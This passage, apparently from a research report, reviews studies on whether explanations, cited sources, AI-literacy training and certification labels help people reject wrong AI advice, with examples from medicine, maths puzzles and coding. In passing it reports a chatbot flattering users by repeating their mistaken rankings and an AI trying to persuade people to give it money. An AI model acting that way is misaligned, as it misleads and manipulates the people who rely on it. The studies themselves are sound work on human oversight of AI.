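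Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to either judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and a confidence percentage, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for logic questions it was a short written argument.

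On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words supporting the answer. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and logic questions, people with explanations tended to do better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects largely offset each other.

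Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on this task, and may have learned to rely on it less.

They also tried showing the case against the AI's answer whenever its confidence was below a threshold. People then agreed with it less often on those items, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, partly because low confidence was a weak sign of error. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 with the lowest confidence, so people who became wary of all 25 risked rejecting more right answers than wrong ones.

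On the beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI helpful when a researcher had written its explanations, compared with 57% when it gave only its confidence. Their accuracy was no better with the explanations.

### When checking is easier than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that such experiments failed because the explanations saved people no effort. Checking an argument about a passage requires reading the passage, and after that people could nearly answer the question themselves. On this account, people choose to overrely on AI, though not always consciously, by weighing the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

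A simple inequality captures the idea. Let *e* be the user's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking. If a check always finds the right answer, it is worthwhile when

*e* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a person earns 50 cents for each right answer and thinks the AI is wrong 20% of the time. Checking the AI's answer is then worth up to 10 cents of effort. If doing the task alone takes 15 cents of effort and checking an explanation takes 5, the person will check only when there is an explanation. If doing the task alone takes only 3 cents of effort, the person will check with or without an explanation.

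Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a line drawn through the maze from the start to that exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall.

In the first study, the line reduced overreliance in large mazes, which were 50 squares wide and hard to solve unaided, but not detectably in small or medium ones. The second study replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right"), which are tedious to follow. People accepted more wrong answers with the directions than with the line, and about as many as with no explanation. In the fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. The last study estimated how much money the explanations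 were worth to people, who valued them more in harder mazes and when the explanations were easier to follow.

The third study made errors as obvious as possible by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Each should have faced three wrong answers, so the result is based on about 45 decisions. The result is also hard to reproduce outside a laboratory, because a system that could detect that its path had crossed a wall could look for another path.

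These studies show that explanations can reduce overreliance without an extra step that forces people to think. But the researchers had made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. For the logic questions, one of Bansal's team had written an argument supporting each wrong option. A real system's explanations for its wrong answers could either reveal the mistake or support the wrong answer, and which they do matters more than whether the system offers explanations at all.

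The inequality can also account for the rival mechanism, since a persuasive explanation may lower *e*, the user's estimate of the chance of error, as well as *c*. If it convinces the person in the example that the AI is wrong only 4% of the time, a check is worth 2 cents, so the person won't make even the 5-cent check. The written directions in the maze study did not seem to have this effect, because people who saw them relied on wrong answers no more than people who saw no explanation. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately removed features that might influence trust, such as a human-like name for the AI.

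### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models usually give reasons without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how such reasons affect people. Their 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the links came from the search engine Perplexity.

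The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's and how accurate people were overall. The last column is their calculated accuracy with a system that is right 90% of the time, assuming they accept its right and wrong answers at the same rates as Theta's.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy in the study | Accuracy with a 90% accurate system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
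| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources had the effect intended for explanations, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones.

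Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. When responses gave an explanation but no sources, right answers scored 5.52 out of 7 and wrong answers 5.51. People evidently saw no difference in quality between the reasons for right and wrong answers, as one would expect if they treated the explanation as a sign of competence.

The last column shows why a company might still find that explanations work. With a system that is right 90% of the time, explanations would raise accuracy by more than nine points and would do better than sources. With one that is right about 75% of the time, explanations and sources would do equally well. Other ways of making answers more persuasive could bring a similar gain.

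Some explanations contained contradictions. According to one response, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it did not. The maze studies suggest that people can catch this kind of error, since they need only read the paragraph. Yet acceptance was still about as high as for wrong answers without an explanation (73%). Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so the questions themselves may account for part of the difference.

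Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Participants opened at least one in about a quarter of the cases where they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, they were right 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they did not, though those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links also led to real and generally accurate pages, which isn't true of every source a language model cites.

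### Putting the evidence on the screen

More people may read evidence if they do not have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed a language model's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the model had misjudged. Participants could open the two documents the model had used in the same window, then chose to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage.

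Explanations made no significant difference to how often participants used the model's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none.

| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

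People in all three groups were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones than those in the study by Kim and colleagues. Warren and colleagues attribute this to the evidence, but their experiment can't confirm it because every group had the documents. Participants could also reject a verdict without finding the right answer, which makes caution easier than in a quiz.

Explanations reduced how much people read. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who saw an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who saw an explanation of the uncertainty. People in this study seem to have used the explanations in place of some of the evidence, without accepting more errors as a result. They might accept more errors if the explanations misrepresented the documents more convincingly. People who trusted the model more also tended to use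 its explanations more and the evidence less, though both correlations were weak.

In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), people accepted both right and wrong advice more often when it came with an explanation. The study asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other adults whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for instance because it recognised effort instead of just saying "good job". GPT-4 labelled each example and was right 80% of the time. On average across the two groups, people agreed with 83% of the right labels and 71% of the wrong ones when they saw only the label, and with 86% and 77% when GPT-4 also gave a written reason.

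Acceptance therefore rose more for the wrong labels than for the right ones. But there were four times as many right labels, so accuracy still rose slightly, from 72% to 74%, though this could be due to chance. People also spent longer on each example, with the tutors taking about 10 seconds instead of 6. Highlighting the relevant words in the praise also slowed people down, but had no clear effect on how often they accepted right or wrong labels.

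People who worked without GPT-4 gave the same wrong answer on 53% of the examples with wrong labels, so GPT-4's influence explains only part of the agreement with those labels. Chen and colleagues also ensured that the first five labels people saw were always right, which may have encouraged people to follow the later ones.

### Misleading explanations

Wrong advice with a convincing reason may harm users more than right advice with a good reason helps them. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 111 medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the trial, the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions about patients, taken from the American medical licensing exam. One group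 had no AI help, another had reliable help, and the third had flawed help that sounded authoritative.

Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, and correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Their confidence was also a poor indicator of whether they were right, so a teacher could not have relied on their doubts to find the mistakes.

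The trial is good evidence of harm but weaker evidence that correct explanations are useless. With 111 students in three groups, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The comparison group had no AI help, so the result does not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice they supported. Teng and colleagues would have needed another group that received the same wrong answers without explanations.

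*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that language model explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, such explanations would improve laypeople's overall accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 62% of the time. A good diagnostic system should easily exceed that, but the patients who received wrong advice would still be worse off. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing reason, presumably because they could recognise the error.

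The pattern can be even worse when users adjust a score instead of accepting or rejecting an answer. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from their CVs, with help from a system that scored each applicant's suitability. Three of the scores were accurate and the other three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw explanations of the scores.

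The explanations had little effect on how closely people followed the accurate scores, but they made people follow the inaccurate ones more closely. A program that measured only average reliance would have recorded a small increase, all of it from the inaccurate scores.

Hunsicker and colleagues think that people notice a wrong score when it violates their expectations, such as when someone with a strong CV gets a low rating. They had expected explanations to make the mismatch more obvious, but the explanations did not. Giving a reason for the low score may instead have made it seem less surprising. The data fit this account, but the researchers made violated expectations central to it only after registering their original hypotheses, so it needs a separate test.

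### Right advice for the wrong reason

The experiments so far concern wrong advice, but an explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. Suppose the X-ray tool correctly reports pneumonia, but its explanation points to a shadow that is really the edge of a rib. A doctor who accepts the result makes the right decision about this patient, but a trainee who believes the explanation may look for rib shadows in other patients.

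In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings. Participants had no help, AI advice alone, AI advice with correct explanations, or AI advice with incorrect explanations. They then did the task without the AI.

People who had received wrong explanations for right advice performed worse, both while working with the AI and afterwards on their own, and their accounts of how to tell the styles apart showed flawed reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect. Students in Vicente and Matute's experiment similarly kept making an AI's errors after they stopped working with it, but here people picked up the mistakes from wrong explanations of correct advice.

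A table of right and wrong advice would not show this damage during use, because accepting right advice counts as appropriate reliance. Yet the damage could weaken the people an organisation expects to catch the system's errors. The risk is greater with language models, because the reason a model writes for its answer may have little to do with how it produced the answer.

### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

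If explanations mostly push people towards advice, designers could use them only when people need a push. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this idea with laypeople who answered science questions and doctors who diagnosed written cases. For each of 30 questions, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change theirs. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

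Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they then accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures cover only cases where the doctor and the AI had first disagreed.

The researchers then gave some participants an explanation supporting the AI's answer when their trust was below 5, or reasons the answer might be wrong when their trust was above 8. In most comparisons, the supporting explanations reduced underreliance at low trust, and the opposing ones reduced overreliance at high trust. Decisions also became more accurate. Showing an explanation every time worked less well, and doctors who always saw supporting explanations became less accurate overall.

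A smaller test used a real language model, Llama 3.1, with 30 people in each group. When trust was low, people who received the adapted explanations rejected 44% of the model's right answers, while people who received none rejected 65%. When trust was high, those with the explanations accepted 42% of its wrong answers, while those without accepted 56%. Across these low- and high-trust cases, accuracy was 68% with the explanations and 58% without.

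The language model wrote ten chains of reasoning for each question, and users saw an opposing explanation only if at least one chain had reached the other answer. Users could therefore take an opposing explanation as a sign of doubt, which may be part of why it helped. Slowing people down may also have contributed to the earlier results, since a ten-second pause when trust was high reduced overreliance without any explanation.

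This use of explanations is promising but would be hard to copy in a hospital, because participants learned the right answer after every question and kept reporting their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from people's behaviour, and all were poor at identifying moments of high or low trust. High trust is also not a mistake when a system is much more accurate than its user. A system that selects its reasons to influence the user could do so for a seller's benefit, so the researchers recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust.

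### What to test before counting explainability as a gain

Explanations help users tell right advice from wrong when they expose errors that the user can easily recognise. The line through a maze wall did this, and so did the population figures that contradicted the claim about Brazil, at least for readers who compared them. An explanation of the X-ray tool's output that points to a particular part of the lung might help a radiologist but not a patient, who cannot tell a cloudy area from a normal one.

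Asking users whether they like an explanation doesn't show whether it helps them tell right advice from wrong. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation: plausibility (whether it seems coherent and understandable), faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its answer), and utility (whether it helps people achieve their goal). User ratings mostly measure plausibility. Even a faithful explanation may not help if checking it takes as long as doing the task.

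Before an assurance program credits a system with better explanations, it should therefore test several things with the people who will use it:

- whether they accept fewer wrong outputs with the explanation than with the same outputs alone, and how many right outputs they reject as a result
- whether this holds for the explanations that the system produces for its own errors, since explanations written by researchers may be easier or harder to see through
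- whether the explanations for right outputs are themselves correct, and how well users do the task afterwards without help
- how much time the explanations take, and whether sources or direct access to the evidence would do more good in that time.

If an explanation makes users more likely to accept right and wrong outputs alike, the program can still report a gain in joint accuracy where the system is reliable enough. It should attribute that gain to greater reliance, because users would be no better prepared for the system's failures. At the hospital, those failures are mostly on portable X-rays, where a doctor may need a clearer image more than further explanation.

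## Does training users reduce reliance on wrong advice?

The hospital could also leave its X-ray tool as it is and train the doctors. One kind of course would teach them to open the tool quickly, enter patients' details correctly and use the results in their reports. This promotes use, and doctors may well follow the tool more often, whether it is right or wrong. Another kind would explain why AI makes mistakes, which may make doctors warier of everything the tool produces. Only a third kind would show them what the tool's errors look like. Doctors would practise on old X-rays with known diagnoses, including some that the tool misread, and learn after each one whether they should have followed it.

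General wariness leads to worse decisions when a tool is usually right. Before the redesign, the hospital's doctors accepted 80% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, and made the right decision on 780 of 1,000 X-rays. Suppose a lecture on AI's mistakes leads them to accept a tenth fewer outputs of each kind, or 72% of the right ones and 36% of the wrong ones. They catch 4 more errors but reject 72 more right outputs, so they make the right decision on only 712 X-rays.

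### What EU law requires

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations that supply AI systems or use them at work to attend to their staff's "AI literacy". The Act defines this as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

The EU AI Act originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened this requirement. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. They must still take account of their staff's knowledge and experience, the setting, and the people on whom they use the system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made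 to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the old and new wording together. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

Article 4 does not require any test of results, and neither did its stricter earlier wording. Under that wording, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, advised that employers did not have to measure what their employees knew. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* reports that the Commission did not require a training certificate.

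Lawmakers made the change because they thought a strict duty would not suit every organisation and would burden small firms in particular. That is reasonable for a shop that uses a chatbot to draft emails, but less so for a hospital. The amendment kept but delayed a separate duty to train the people who oversee high-risk systems. Under the Act, the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, must also recommend common objectives for AI literacy. The Board could recommend that organisations check whether trained staff catch errors, but the article does not require it to.

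Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, say there is no published evidence that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 requires. They suggest one reason is that employers mostly want training to raise productivity, so courses teach people to get good output from AI but not to recognise when that output is misleading. Courses also have no minimum standard to meet, and researchers designed the existing literacy questionnaires for students and the general public.

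Velasco and colleagues report that the UK plans to train 10 million workers by 2030 with companies including Google, Microsoft and IBM, and that people who finish the free online courses earn a digital badge. Like the UK's count of assurance companies, the number of badges could grow without any change in how many wrong outputs people accept. Velasco and colleagues advise the EU not to introduce a certificate until there is a sound way to measure whether training improves understanding. Such a measure still wouldn't show whether people who understand AI better act differently when it is wrong.

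### Trained physicians in Pakistan

Before they tested the traffic light for medical advice, Qazi and colleagues ran two trials with physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had training in AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of access to a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of flawed advice. The training in the flawed-advice trial was a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

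| | Access trial | Flawed-advice trial |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 58 completed it | 44 |
| What the groups received | Usual references, with or without a language model | GPT-4o's advice, either unaltered or with errors in three of six cases |
| Average reasoning score | 71.4% with the model, 42.6% without | 73.3% with flawed advice, 84.9% with unaltered advice |
| Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |

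Physicians with access to the model did much better than those without it and took about as long per case. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. Even after training, these physicians either rejected some of its good advice or did not get its best answers.

In the flawed-advice trial, the preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases for physicians given flawed advice, compared with 90.5% for those given unaltered advice. Consulting the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group did so. The trial's registry record, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Only half of the cases contained an error. If the errors reduced accuracy only in those cases, the reduction there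 was about 28 percentage points.

Neither trial shows whether the training worked, because all the physicians received it. The course may have halved the harm from flawed advice, if untrained physicians would have lost 30 points, or had no effect, if they would have lost the same 14 points as the trained ones. Qazi and colleagues conclude from the access trial that physicians critically need education in AI, but they compared physicians who had a model with physicians who did not. Measuring the course's effect would require training a random half of the physicians and then giving flawed advice to some in each half.

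*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions research suggesting that AI support may help more when it comes with training. The American trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by only two points, is a poor substitute for the missing comparison, because physicians without AI scored 74% there and 43% in the Pakistani trial. The Pakistani physicians had much more to gain from a good model, with or without a course.

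Some of the 14 points may also reflect the loss of correct advice rather than overreliance. When the researchers put an error into the advice for a case, they also removed the correct advice, so a physician who spotted the error still had to solve the case without help. In the access trial, physicians without the model did far worse than those who had it. A third group given no advice would have shown how many of the 14 points came from losing the correct advice.

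Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object more generally that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. The physicians might have done just as badly if the same errors had come from a textbook or a senior colleague. The experiment mentioned earlier supports this objection, since physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount whether they attributed wrong advice to an AI or to a human expert. The objection affects what a course should teach, though it makes the harm to patients no smaller. If the weakness is deference to advice in general, lessons on how language models work may not address it, and practice in checking a diagnosis against the evidence may do more good.

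Zwaan and colleagues also propose a four-zone framework to guide clinicians on when to defer to an AI, scrutinise it or collaborate with it. This is more useful than a general warning because it allows for cases where the doctor should follow the AI. But to use it, a doctor has to know which zone a case belongs in. At the hospital, that would mean knowing how much more often the tool errs on portable images.

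Medical students had trouble judging AI's influence on them even after a lecture on its limits. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students such a lecture, then had them rank the possible diagnoses in a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether it had improved their answers. Here too, everyone attended the lecture, so its effect is unknown.

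### A short lesson about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The control text briefly introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. The other text, a lesson, also explained how ChatGPT works, described its limitations and risks, and gave tips for using it, with screenshots of its mistakes. Students spent about four minutes on the lesson and one on the control text.

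They then solved eight maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Overall, students accepted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations.

| | Accepted right recommendations | Accepted wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Control text | 80.9% | 55.9% |
| Lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% |

The 7-point fall in acceptance of wrong recommendations could easily be due to chance, while the 18-point fall for right ones was statistically significant. Students who read the lesson were, if anything, worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. If the system were right 90% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, students would respond appropriately in 62% of cases after the lesson and 77% after the control text.

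The study is too small to show that such lessons don't work. Its results are consistent with anything from a 27-point fall in acceptance of wrong recommendations to a 13-point rise. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

When students rejected a wrong recommendation, they had four other answers to choose from, one of which was right. They rejected wrong recommendations 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times (32%), when guessing would have given 25%. Many of them evidently couldn't solve the puzzles, and no lesson about ChatGPT would have changed that. Knowledge of the task does help people resist wrong advice, though *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that experience weakened the effect of wrong advice on the radiologists tested by Dratsch and colleagues but didn't remove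 it.

Students who took longer over a recommendation were less likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. The extra time may simply reflect doubt, which helped only when the recommendation was wrong, so these results don't clearly favour slower thinking.

The lesson would have looked more effective on a course evaluation form. Students who read the lesson were more likely than the control group to say they had learned how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. They did not report learning significantly more about its limitations, perhaps because they already knew them.

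### Programmers who know more about AI

A study of programmers found a similar pattern without training them. In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment in which programmers received good or bad coding advice from AI. Those with higher AI literacy took less advice, "especially while receiving bad advice, but not exclusively". The sample was 542 American programmers, according to a summary of the same name by the company OwnYourAI.

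The researchers had hoped that AI literacy would make programmers more selective about which advice they accepted. Their registered plan, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, describes a coding assistant whose code fails because it cannot see a data file and guesses the column names. A programmer who doesn't realise this may conclude that the assistant is incompetent and ignore its good advice on the next task. The researchers expected programmers with higher AI literacy to understand the cause, reject the bad code and then be readier than others to accept good advice.

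This is a good argument for teaching people why a system fails, because they can then make up for what it lacks. The experiment is weaker evidence for training, since people who know more about AI may also be better programmers and would catch more errors anyway. Knowledge of AI can also increase reliance. In an experiment cited in the plan, people who read instructions about AI delegated decisions to it 14 percentage points more often. Since the AI improved people's results on average, the extra reliance may well have been justified.

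### Prompts that discourage flattery

So far, the advice has been the same whatever the user did. But chatbot users can cause some of the errors themselves, because language models tend to agree with them. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested whether better prompts could prevent this.

The study's 60 participants, who had little experience with chatbots, ranked items by their importance for surviving various imagined emergencies. They made a ranking alone, discussed it with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. On average, about two of the items a participant first chose were not among those experts had ranked highest. When participants started with more of these mistakes, the chatbot tended to repeat more of them in its advice, and the more it repeated, the worse the final rankings were.

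After two such tasks, everyone watched a video on AI and its tendency to agree with users. Half then learned general rules for clear prompts. The other half learned to leave their own assumptions out of a prompt, ask for criticism and request evidence. Both groups did two more tasks.

The only clear effect of the training against flattery was that, compared with the general training, it made the chatbot much less likely to put a participant's mistaken item where the participant had placed it. The chatbot still repeated as many of the mistaken items as before, but in different positions, and final rankings did not become more accurate. The reduced copying may be partly a return to normal, because on a related measure the advice to this group had matched people's mistakes more closely at the start.

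Everyone in the experiment learned about flattery from the video, so the results cannot show how either kind of training compares with none. Still, accuracy did not detectably improve after training in either group. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that teaching people to write better prompts may not be enough and that developers need to change the systems too.

### Practice in judging answers

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. After an introduction to how language models work and fail, small groups received a task and a draft prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, then tried it and judged the answer, which let them check their prediction. They revised the prompt if necessary.

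Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, and so did pupils from other classes who had not attended. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and the pupils did not know this.

| | With the workshop | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted good prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted poor prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
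| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Unlike Puppart and Aru's lesson, the workshop does not seem to have made pupils much warier of good material. Acceptance fell by 15 points for poor prompts but only 5 for good ones, and the smaller fall could be due to chance. Pupils who attended the workshop were also more accurate at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Replacing a good prompt with their own tended to worsen results for pupils who had not attended, but not for those who had.

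These results have several weaknesses. The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the workshop classes may already have been better at science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and their results might have changed the averages. The workshop group's advantage on a standard measure of how well pupils distinguished good prompts from poor ones could be due to chance. Finally, a pupil who accepts a poor prompt can still notice that the answer is inadequate, so accepting a poor prompt is different from accepting a wrong answer.

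Questionnaires would again have been a poor substitute for observing pupils' behavior. Pupils' answers about their trust in AI, its usefulness and their familiarity with it had almost no correlation with their scores and did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot. The workshop barely changed those answers.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, found another case in which behaviour changed more than attitudes. They randomly assigned 274 American adults to watch a video about the history of AI or to play the part of a language model in training. The players predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and chose between responses, and they saw their score after each choice. An AI then tried to persuade each participant to donate to a charity, hand over money for no stated reason, or choose a particular hotel.

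People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than people who had watched the video, though the uncertainty range runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about two-thirds. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so a trust survey would have shown no difference between them.

It is less clear whether the game made people more discerning. Players were less likely than others to agree to the AI's request in all three situations, including the appeal for a real children's charity. Among people who paid, players gave more to the charity than others did and less to the AI that had no cause, but these groups were small. The feedback also taught players how a model learns, but not which of its requests or recommendations they should accept.

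None of these studies compared a lecture with giving professionals practice on the errors of the system they use. There is some reason to expect practice to work better. In the experiments described earlier, where AI assistants were consistently wrong, people adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice only if they learned the true answers. Doctors who use the X-ray tool may wait weeks for a patient's final diagnosis and may never connect it with the tool's output.

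A practice session would need a higher share of errors than doctors see in ordinary work. Fifty X-rays chosen at random would include about five that the tool had misread, which is too few to learn from. If the hospital chose 25 correct outputs and 25 wrong ones, it would have to tell the doctors the true error rates, or they might think the tool is wrong half the time.

Suppose the session leads doctors to accept 10% of the wrong outputs on portable images instead of 40%, and 70% of the right ones instead of 80%, with no change on images from the fixed machine. In every 1,000 X-rays, they would catch about 20 more errors and reject about 13 more right outputs. They would decide correctly on about 787, compared with 780 before any training and 712 after the lecture.

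## What do certificates and trust labels tell users about reliability?

Most people who use an AI system will never get the chance to learn from its errors how reliable it is. A certificate gives them the result of someone else's examination instead. *Certification of AI* (2020), from the German engineering academy acatech, defines certification as confirmation by independent third parties, usually for a limited period, that something meets specified standards, norms or guidelines. How much a certificate shows about an AI system's reliability therefore depends on the standard, and a standard need not limit how often the system may be wrong.

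### What certifiers examine

If the vendor of the X-ray tool adds a "Certified AI" badge to its login screen, the badge could refer to several things.

| Subject of the certificate | What the certifier examines | What it shows about the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's management of AI | Policies, records, responsibilities and risk reviews | The vendor has procedures for finding and handling errors |
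| The tool | Its output on test images with known diagnoses | How often one version was wrong on those images |
| A person, such as an auditor or a doctor | Exam answers or work on sample cases | Nothing directly, though a skilled person may find more of its errors |

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations should govern the AI they develop or use, belongs in the first row. The security site SimeonOnSecurity compares it with ISO 27001, the equivalent standard for information security. Organisations with an ISO 27001 certificate still suffer breaches, because the certificate shows that they follow and review a defined process, not that their systems can resist an attack. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate likewise shows that a company documents and reviews its AI processes, but it is no evidence that the company's models give consistent output when someone tries to make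 them fail.

The X-ray vendor could hold this certificate while its tool misread 34% of images from portable machines. It might have recorded that figure, judged the risk acceptable and set a review date, as its procedures require. A vendor with good procedures may well be more likely than others to find and fix such a fault. But a doctor who sees the badge is likely to draw the stronger conclusion that someone has checked the tool's readings.

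This can happen without anyone lying. The vendor might correctly state on its website that its management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. The hospital's purchasing department then lists the product as "ISO-certified AI", and the login screen's designer shortens this to "Certified AI". The British focus groups described earlier made the same kind of mistake when they took a padlock symbol to mean that somebody had approved a website.

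A label can mislead users even when its criteria cover reliability. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, awards a Digital Trust Label to digital services that meet 35 criteria, grouped under security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. An auditor reports on each criterion, a separate committee checks the report, and the company must correct any failings before it receives the label. One requirement under reliability is that the provider safeguard continuity of service. A chatbot that is available day and night could meet that requirement and still give wrong answers.

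For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people about using this label for AI. Eight indicated that its definition of reliability covered what they had in mind. Another suggested requiring the AI to have been right 99% of the time "rather than 80%", and some feared that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

A certificate based on the tool's own output comes closest to what a doctor wants to know, but much depends on the test. In TÜV AUSTRIA's *AI is not a sure-fire success*, Andreas Gruber, who runs the certification company's AI-testing venture, says the key is "independent, representative test data". Independent data are cases the developer did not use to build the model. They matter because a model can do well on familiar cases and badly on new ones. Representative data contain the same mix of cases as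 ordinary use.

The test also has to be large enough. To claim with 95% confidence that a tool's error rate is below 1%, a certifier needs about 300 test cases without a mistake, or more if the tool makes some mistakes. A tool that is wrong 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 300 cases in a row right.

If the certificate reports only an overall error rate, doctors won't learn from it that the tool does much worse on portable images, however large the test was.

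### Labels on imaginary systems

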